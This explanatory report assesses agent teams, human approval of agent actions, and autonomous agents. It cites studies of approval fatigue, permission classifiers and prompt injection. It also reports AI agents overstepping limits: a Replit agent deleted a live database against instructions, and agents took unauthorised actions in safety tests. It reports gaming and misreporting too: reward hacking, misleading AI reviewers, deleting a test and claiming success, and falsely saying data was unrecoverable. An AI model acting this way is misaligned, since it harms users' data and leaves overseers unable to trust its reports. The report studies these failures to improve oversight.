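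These results also show that a low success rate alone doesn't justify a team. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar accuracy when working alone, at 21% and 25%. Both would have qualified for extra agents under the 45% rule, but the team raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 35 points and Gemini's by less than one. Switching to a stronger model would have helped more in both cases. GPT-5.5 reached only 58% with the team, while the three strongest models scored 61% to 70% alone.

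For those three models, the verifier caused much of the harm. It approved 87% of their wrong answers, and the team expressed less doubt about its answers than the single agent did. The verifier was too strict in other cases. Working alone, GPT-6 Astra needed four calls to work out whether any American metropolitan area had more reports of identity theft than of fraud. The team's verifier rejected a table labelled "Fraud and Other" as evidence about fraud, and after 41 calls the team reported that nobody could determine the answer.

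All of these tasks ask questions about data, so the results may not carry over to building software. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) instead gave agents 24 hours to build machine-learning systems for past competitions. On 14 competitions, a single continuous session of the model GLM 5.2 did well enough to win a medal 56% of the time. When the researchers encouraged the agent to delegate to subagents, the rate was 45%, although the difference could be due to chance. For three agents that shared a machine and messaged each other, it was 33%.

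When the model was strong, the single session also matched or beat four more elaborate published systems. One reason may be that it kept reusing its own code and saved results, which a stateless worker would first have to find and understand. With a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, one of the four systems did slightly better, but the difference was too small to be conclusive.

Model usage cost about $12 per run in the continuous session, six times as much as in a system that regularly started fresh sessions, because the harness kept sending the growing history back to the model. The difference hardly mattered in this experiment, because 24 hours on the graphics chip cost at least $24. It would matter more to a company that runs thousands of long sessions on ordinary computers.

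Length is the best remaining reason to divide a job that one strong agent could otherwise do. *OrchBench* (2026) uses simulations to compare teams with a single agent that has to compress its history whenever its context window fills up. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, teams had a large average advantage in quality of 0.302. At 128,000 tokens the average advantage was only 0.007, and teams did worse in 82% of the combinations of model and problem. They were still far ahead on problems with 100 subtasks, where the single agent compressed its history an average of 240 times. The shop's 20 steps would fit easily into a modern context window, so its owner has little reason to split up the repair, except perhaps to have a second agent check the deletion.

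## Does human approval make an agent's actions safer?

Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions can prevent serious harm, but people who approve a long series of commands one at a time seem to miss most of the dangerous ones. The amount of protection depends on what needs approval, how often people have to give it, and what they can see when deciding.

### Four things a person can approve

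The shop's engineer could approve every command in the 20-step repair before the agent runs it. She could approve the plan by reading the steps beforehand, changing any she dislikes and then letting the agent carry it out. She could approve only exceptions, such as the deletion, and let everything else run without her. Or she could review the finished result. This works well for a coding agent, whose changes can wait in a separate copy until a developer accepts them, but the disk repair will have already deleted the files by the time she reviews it.

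Who reviews an agent's actions greatly affects how often the agent interrupts people. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. A second AI agent reviewed them instead and rejected seven. Codex found another way to proceed after four of the rejections and stopped to ask a person about the other three.

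Some products let the reviewer change a proposed action as well as approve or reject it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two kinds of approval in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. In one, the user confirms the proposed action. In the other, the agent hands control to the user, who can change the details or add information before anything happens. The shop's engineer might need the second kind if the agent proposes deleting several folders and one of them should be kept.

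### Why ask a person at all?

The usual argument for approval is that an engineer reviewing the agent's actions may know things the agent doesn't, such as that the accountants still need last year's exports. She can also stop an irreversible action before it happens, and if the action turns out to be fine, her review delays it by a few minutes.

Approval also makes somebody responsible. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), people can attribute responsibility when they can trace a system's behaviour to a human who understood and could influence it. An engineer who approves a command at 3 a.m. that she can't evaluate doesn't meet this test, though her employer can still blame her for the result.

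Some experimental evidence supports supervision. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people overseeing agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent. They often avoided it by ending the task as soon as the agent behaved unexpectedly, which is safe but doesn't get the work done. They also concentrated on the path the agent had chosen and noticed less of the rest of the page.

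### When is checking worth the effort?

Approval makes sense only if checking an action takes less effort than doing the work. Suppose a share *q* of requests are harmful, the reviewer catches a share *c* of these, and each review takes time *r*. The time she spends for each harmful action she stops is

*r* / (*qc*)

If one request in 1,000 is harmful and each review takes 15 seconds, a perfect reviewer spends about four hours for every harmful action stopped. A reviewer who catches only one in seven harmful requests spends about 29 hours. That might still be worthwhile if the harmful action would destroy a company's customer records, but not if it would overwrite a scratch file.

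Effort also affects how many mistakes people catch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked with AI suggestions on a labelling task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. Explanations don't necessarily help. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations reduced people's over-reliance on AI when verifying an answer was easier than solving the task alone, but could otherwise increase it. If the shop's agent explains that a folder contains only temporary files, the explanation helps the engineer if she can check it by opening the folder with one click, but otherwise it may just reassure her.

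The reviewer also needs time, knowledge and authority. According to a Social Science Research Council primer based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, effective oversight requires knowing what the system can and cannot do, seeing enough of its actions, having real control and intervening in time. An engineer who can reject an agent's actions has less real authority if their manager complains about every delay.

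### Anthropic's test with 1,053 reviewers

The largest test of approvals comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but no dangerous command ever ran.

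Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. Claude Code's permission classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, from which the full breakdown follows:

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked it** | 137 | 800 |
| **Classifier allowed it** | 6 | 110 |

If either a tester or the classifier could veto a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone. At their overall rate, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so those commands were apparently harder for people too. A human might still be useful as the second check. The testers had to deal with every prompt, and someone who saw only a few doubtful commands might pay more attention to them.

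The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, the decline in attention as people approve many mostly harmless actions. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was random, so the testers who saw it late may have differed from the others, for instance by working faster.

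Fatigue can't be the main reason for the poor result, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early in a session. Shorter shifts might bring the share who didn't approve it from 5% back up to 17%, which would still be far too low for a safety check.

### How people treat real prompts

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people approve prompts without reading them.

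That may well be true, but a high approval rate is weak evidence for it, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's reviewing agent approves about 99% of real requests, yet it denied 90% of the test cases in which a coding agent overstepped. Similarly, developers reject plans for many reasons unrelated to danger, such as disliking the design or having forgotten to mention a requirement. The 39% suggests that people read plans and feel free to refuse them, but it doesn't measure how often they would notice a dangerous step.

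Users' settings are better evidence of frustration with prompts. In June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules cover every command that starts with the name of a programming language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules among OpenAI's staff, including one that always allowed a command for running Codex without its restrictions. If prompts annoy users enough, an approval system can end up with less human review than its designers intended.

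Anthropic also looked for actual harm by having an AI model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. The model scored the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode, where the classifier decides.

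These percentages can't show that auto mode caused less harm, because users chose their own mode. Somebody working on a live database may keep manual approval on, so manual sessions may involve riskier work. The percentages also leave out sessions that the safety system never flagged. If it flagged auto mode sessions three times as often as manual ones, the same percentages would mean slightly more harm per auto mode session overall. And if the grading model misses the same dangers as the classifier, auto mode will look safer than it is.

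### Would an engineer do better on her own system?

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, in an environment where nothing they valued could break, which probably matters a lot. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence that people over-relied on AI and four without such evidence. All four used experts doing tasks from their own field. Where experts on realistic tasks did over-rely on AI, the effect was much weaker.

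The shop's engineer would probably catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, because she knows which folders matter and will have to deal with the consequences if she approves the wrong deletion. Nobody has measured how many more she would catch. But the testers may have done better than people do at work, because they knew someone was evaluating them and the command was clearly dangerous, whereas real mistakes are often subtle.

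The study also does not report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier each blocked. This makes the comparison less informative, because a reviewer who rejected every command would have scored 100%.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment independently. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approvals don't lead to safe behaviour, but notes that the classifier would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He wants more independent confirmation, especially of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems a business runs on). Repairing the shop's live database would be one such change.

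In the nearest independent comparison, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Ting Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach. In a second group, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participants, who blocked 53.9% of the overreach.

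Since the model referred every case of overreach to a person, both figures measure human judgement. Cutting the number of approval prompts from 18 to 10 didn't make people more discerning, though 18 may be too few to tire anyone.

A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This group blocked only about 40% of the overreach, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 cases that went ahead. Participants in all three groups still reported a high sense of control.

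These people did far better than Anthropic's testers, but the tasks were very different. The prompts were in plain language, the session lasted about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, so there were many to catch. Some of the misses are also debatable. Of the 34 people who had to approve or reject each action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but many travellers would be glad of it.

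### The ironies of automation

Supervising machines was difficult long before AI agents. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) discussed how automating an industrial process can add to the problems with its human operators instead of removing them. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) explains that automation takes over the easy parts of a job and can make the remaining parts harder. The operator mostly watches, gets less practice, and needs time to switch from monitoring to control when the system fails. After two years of approving disk repairs, the shop's engineer may be out of practice when the agent gets stuck.

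*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the same argument to agents. An agent's user has to judge its steps while pursuing her own goal, and the agent produces plans, reasoning and tool results faster than she can read them. The paper also warns of a feedback loop, because inattentive reviewers give bad feedback and developers often train models on human feedback.

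Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output and discount contrary information. It leads people to follow bad advice (errors of commission) and to miss problems the machine didn't point out (errors of omission). In a 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues, cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, university students on a simulated flight task followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when they had the automation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports, from a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, that people skip independent checks especially often when they have a lot to attend to.

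Permission prompts give the reviewer a chance to reject a bad command, but they help much less when the agent leaves out a necessary step. If the shop's agent never tests last night's backup, no prompt appears for the missing test. The engineer could approve 20 sensible-looking commands without noticing that the test was missing, though she might notice it in a written plan.

If attention is limited, asking about everything could be less safe than asking selectively. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this with a simulated reviewer whose reliability after ℓ reviews is

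*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

In one version of Turan's model, the reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. Turan applied this to 125 coding-agent actions, most of them difficult to judge, and used an AI model to score their risk. Sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest 64% reduced this to 42%.

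Turan acknowledges that this optimum follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and nobody has fitted the fatigue curve to real reviewers. Anthropic's testers, for example, were far from perfect at the start. But the simulation does show how an attacker could exploit fatigue. When the attacker hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones and the system sent most of them for approval, the tired reviewer approved the malicious one 40% of the time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Google DeepMind researchers expect real attacks of this kind, as well as attacks that show reviewers a harmless-looking summary.

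### What the reviewer needs to see

An approval prompt can be accurate and still not show the reviewer that an action is dangerous. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. A prompt injection in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, and the reviewer can recognise the problem only by connecting the request with the user's original restriction and the earlier copying of the raw rows.

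Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the approval prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 per version. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's restriction and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
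| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and the consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

More information was clearly associated with fewer bad approvals, but it took twice as long to read. It is less certain that the linked version works better than the plain log, since the estimated difference of 7.9 percentage points has a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Half the requests were unsafe, which gave people reason to be suspicious, so they might read the same prompts less carefully at work. Even with the best version, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, although the researchers had made sure that its statements were correct. In a real product, software would have to work out the consequence of each request itself, and reviewers would not see any consequence it missed.

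The shop's agent could apply the idea with a request that few people would approve by accident: "Delete the folder exports_2025? It holds the files you told me to keep for the accountants."

A clearer display can also increase confidence without improving judgement. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on how users check the record of a web-browsing agent's work. The final design, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped people find errors faster. It had no meaningful effect on accuracy, and when people using it missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

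### Reviewing the finished work

Checking only the result avoids constant interruptions, but people can be just as confident when they miss a mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me*, a laboratory study by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), 36 people used a coding agent to write short Python functions. Some of the agent's code was correct, some failed a visible test, and some passed the tests despite containing a "silent" defect. Participants were told that the tests covered only basic functionality.

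Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. The improvement may have come from the feedback or from practice. In 79% of the cases where they failed to fix a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better sign of success than their confidence. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

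Programming skill mattered too. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A company that wants good reviews should therefore choose reviewers who know the subject, and can't assume that heavy users of agents will be good at checking the agents' work.

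Participants checked more carefully after a visible failure, but not for long. They caught half of the silent defects that came immediately after one, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but the results suggest that one visible failure won't keep a reviewer alert for months. Automated tests that make silent mistakes visible would probably help more than reminders to be careful.

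### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for certain listed purposes, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The shop's repair agent would almost certainly not count as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page states that the company providing a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with oversight measures that match its risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, and override or ignore that output. They must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state. Stopping safely could be difficult for an agent in the middle of a repair, since a half-finished job may be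 more dangerous than either the original fault or the completed fix.

Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the law considers the two-person check disproportionate.

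The Act also names automation bias, requiring providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the system. But the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study knew that the tests were incomplete, and most still missed the silent defects in the first round. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that by focusing on providers, the law doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can supply a good warning, but the employer decides whether a reviewer handles ten cases a day or 500. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that traditional compliance tests can't easily establish whether oversight is effective.

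Companies have some time to work this out. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A 2026 amendment to the Act postponed both dates.

### Which approvals are worth keeping?

Human approval adds the least safety when it is required for every routine command. The tester study suggests that when a good classifier is available, a person clicking through the same prompts would catch almost nothing extra, and the interruptions tempt users to turn the checks off altogether. Without a classifier, removing the prompts would leave no check, so even a poor human one may be worth having until there are firm limits on what the agent can do.

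Reviewing plans is a better use of people's time. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising agents with 48 participants on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the strategies based on plans, but plans helped people much less consistently to stop a problematic action once it was visible. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, which is risky because the agent may change course. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems keep their limits in place when an agent departs from its plan. In the shop's case, approving a plan to clear temporary files shouldn't also allow the agent to delete old exports.

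A separate approval still makes sense for the few actions that nobody can undo, provided that the reviewer knows the system and the approval prompt gives her the facts. This fits Anthropic's advice about production changes. OpenAI also requires users to approve Codex's access to each app it operates on their computer, even if the reviewing agent handles other requests.

Reviewing finished work is useful when someone can reverse the work and the reviewer has enough time to test it. An advanced programmer who catches 57% of silent defects is well worth having if the team can fix the missed ones the following week, but that rate would be unacceptable for payments that have already left the bank.

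The shop's engineer might therefore see one plan and one deletion request per repair. The request should show the exact folder, its newest files, the time of the last backup that someone has successfully restored, and any instruction it might conflict with. If she doesn't answer, the agent should leave the files alone. Before the agent shows its choice, the owner could have her name the folder she would clear, since *Trusting the Tool* reports that deciding first reduces over-reliance. The owner could also use Anthropic's method of occasionally substituting a dangerous-looking request that does nothing, to check whether she still reads the requests.

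## What do fully autonomous agents achieve, and how do they fail?

If the shop's owner stops waking the engineer, the agent must do the whole repair alone, including the deletion, and nobody sees the result until morning. Agents that work without approvals have done impressive research and programming, mostly where a program could score each attempt and a bad attempt did little harm. They have done worse on ordinary office work judged by the people who needed it. Some of their failures are hard to spot because the agent reports that the job went well.

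### The case for leaving people out

An agent that needs human approval may wait for hours. If an engineer works from nine to five on weekdays and the agent needs her approval at a random moment in the week, it will wait about 15 hours on average, because nights and weekends make up three-quarters of the week. Paying someone to be on call shortens the wait, but it may still be too long. In Tian and colleagues' test, agents had only four to twelve minutes to repair each fault.

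Human review also limits how much agents can do. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents proposed and tested 1,601 methods of training other models. Checking each proposal for 15 minutes would have taken one person ten full working weeks.

Human intervention can even make the result worse. Suppose an agent's action is right with probability *a*. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong actions but spoils a share *u* of the right ones, for instance by rejecting them. The success rate after review is

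*a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

which is higher than *a* only if *c*/*u* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). If the agent is right 90% of the time, the reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong action as to spoil a right one. If it is right 99% of the time, she has to be more than 99 times as likely.

Real reviewers may not be that good. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people shown the best approval prompt blocked 76% of the unsafe requests and 14% of the safe ones. If more than about 84% of an agent's requests are safe, reviewers like these would block more safe requests than unsafe ones, which would lower the agent's success rate.

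However, the formula gives both kinds of error equal weight. Rejecting a sensible clean-up wastes a few minutes, while approving the wrong deletion could lose the shop a day's orders, so even an error-prone reviewer may be worth having for the deletion. The argument for leaving people out is stronger when mistakes do little harm, as when an agent is choosing which experiment to run next.

### What agents now do by themselves

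METR's time horizons for public models have reached 27 hours, and Cursor has run a team of agents for about a week. Chen and colleagues' experiment is more informative about full autonomy because they compared agents with people and tested whether human direction helped.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had to fix ten common faults in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. In each round, an agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing how well it worked. A separate AI model then checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions. If the code passed, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes and another program scored it. Every round started in a fresh session,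 but the agent kept a file of what it had already tried.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of three to five such scores. The mean fell to zero if the model failed to improve on even one benchmark. The scoring program also disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

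For all ten faults, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

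The contest was uneven because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it somewhat. Chen and colleagues don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose what to measure, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

They also ran 30 searches that started from a researcher's idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. This supports letting agents choose the direction, although it doesn't show that the researchers' ideas did harm. People had already made the most important choices, including which faults to fix, how to measure them and which shortcuts to forbid.

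In an early trial on a stronger model, an agent using Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. That version reached 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

Outside a controlled experiment, it is harder to tell how much people contributed to a discovery. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that a Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate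 copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

Anthropic denied that users' conversations could have been the source. According to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026), the company said it had not trained Claude on them and that its biology team could not access them. The denial doesn't address how much people guided the agents. If people told them where to look and what would count as interesting, the find is good evidence that agents can work at scale but poor evidence that they can work independently. A full record of the instructions would help settle this. As of early October, the function of the enzymes was still unknown.

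### Why agents that do well on benchmarks still fail at ordinary work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested whether agents can do its own staff's work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models each attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to planning research, with one attempt per task and no human help. They had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. Epoch graded the work against the standard it expects of its employees, and a score of 100% meant that it would be fine to automate the task.

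*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round in November. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

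Work that meets 65% of the requirements can still be useless if it misses the important ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the output of the models it was testing so tightly that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A manager who noticed the mistake could have the experiment repeated, but would otherwise come away with a false belief about the models.

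Hong and colleagues argue that benchmarks can make AI look closer to doing real jobs than it is, because benchmarks often use tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models for the tests. Many benchmarks also compare AI with earlier models instead of with people.

Cheating inflates some scores too. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under normal instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating.

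Feedback may explain much of the contrast between Epoch's results and those of Chen and colleagues, whose agents got a score after each attempt and could try again. If a single attempt has a 2% chance of being excellent, 150 independent attempts have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰) of producing at least one excellent result. This helps only if something can reliably pick out that result. Epoch's models had no scoring program and were poor judges themselves. Hong found that they relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work.

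The shop's repair has a clear test of success, but the agent can't try 150 deletions on the live database and keep the best one. It could do that on a copy.

Epoch's study is less informative about how much office work AI can do overall. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and the staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch drops every task that models master, the remaining tasks will always look too hard for them. The study also gives models a single attempt, while most new employees get comments on a first draft. That is harsh by comparison, but it is a reasonable test for an agent that nobody will supervise.

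### Destructive actions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, reported that a Replit coding agent he was trying out had deleted his project's live database, although he had told it to make no changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent also said the data couldn't be restored, but Lemkin tried anyway and got it back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

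Lemkin had told the agent not to make changes, but its permissions still allowed it to delete the database. The agent's false claim that the data couldn't be recovered could have done as much harm as the deletion, because a less persistent user might have given up on the data.

Agents can also exceed their authority while professionals are testing them. In August 2026, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents using the two companies' models had taken unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. The shop's owner shouldn't assume she can prevent such actions if AI safety specialists can't always do so.

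Nobody knows how common serious incidents are. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. An AI classifier labelled 622 of them as destructive actions. It also rated 121 of all 3,607 as severe, meaning the harm was irreversible or critical. The reports are unverified, and some may involve agents a person was supervising. They can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because people seldom post when nothing goes wrong.

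### Cheating on the task

An agent cheats, or "reward hacks", when it meets the measure of success without properly doing the job. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by an AI security start-up, reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks. The rate is an average over 25 scenarios. Seven of the models show how widely the rates vary:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
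|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario that closely resembles the repair at the shop. An agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not file a report. A monitor that measured only free space would have recorded a success.

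Even a low rate of cheating adds up when an agent works every night. If it runs once a night and the runs are independent, an agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs has a 21% chance of cheating at least once in 30 nights, and one that cheats in 8% has a 92% chance. The real chances may be lower, because Gray Swan presumably chose scenarios with an opportunity to cheat.

Such small offences may be a sign of worse behaviour when more is at stake, as the headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, suggests. That is plausible, but a low cheating rate on one set of tasks doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. GPT-6.2 Astra cheats least in Gray Swan's tests, yet the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) warns of reward hacking in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He also argues that the model has great difficulty working out what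 a user wants. The user feedback he reports is mostly negative, which is weaker evidence than a controlled test but fits Astra's 65% at Epoch.

Chen and colleagues' agents cheated in 39 of their 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases they resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight they tried to mislead the AI model that reviewed their proposals. None of the reported methods came from a cheating attempt. Chen and colleagues caught the cheating by having AI models read the records afterwards, but they warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

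When many agents run at once, cheating can also spread among them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's attempt, 34% of agents cheated.

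The habit also carried over to new work. On a different problem with no teammates' work to copy, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't seen anyone's work. An owner who runs a team of agents should therefore reject cheats and also remove them from any shared record.

Telling an agent not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. In Kouremetis's experiment, a list of forbidden behaviours and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four of the 22 models cheated more when told not to.

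### Poor work presented as finished

An agent can also do a job badly and give no sign of it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. One agent was converting a set of tests to a new version of a program. When it couldn't convert one of the tests, it deleted that test and reported that the conversion was complete.

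This kind of failure occurred in only about 170 of 8,600 sessions, but it is more harmful than one the agent reports. If the shop's agent reports that it couldn't verify the backup, the engineer can check it in the morning, but if it wrongly reports a good backup, she may not discover the problem until she needs to restore the orders.

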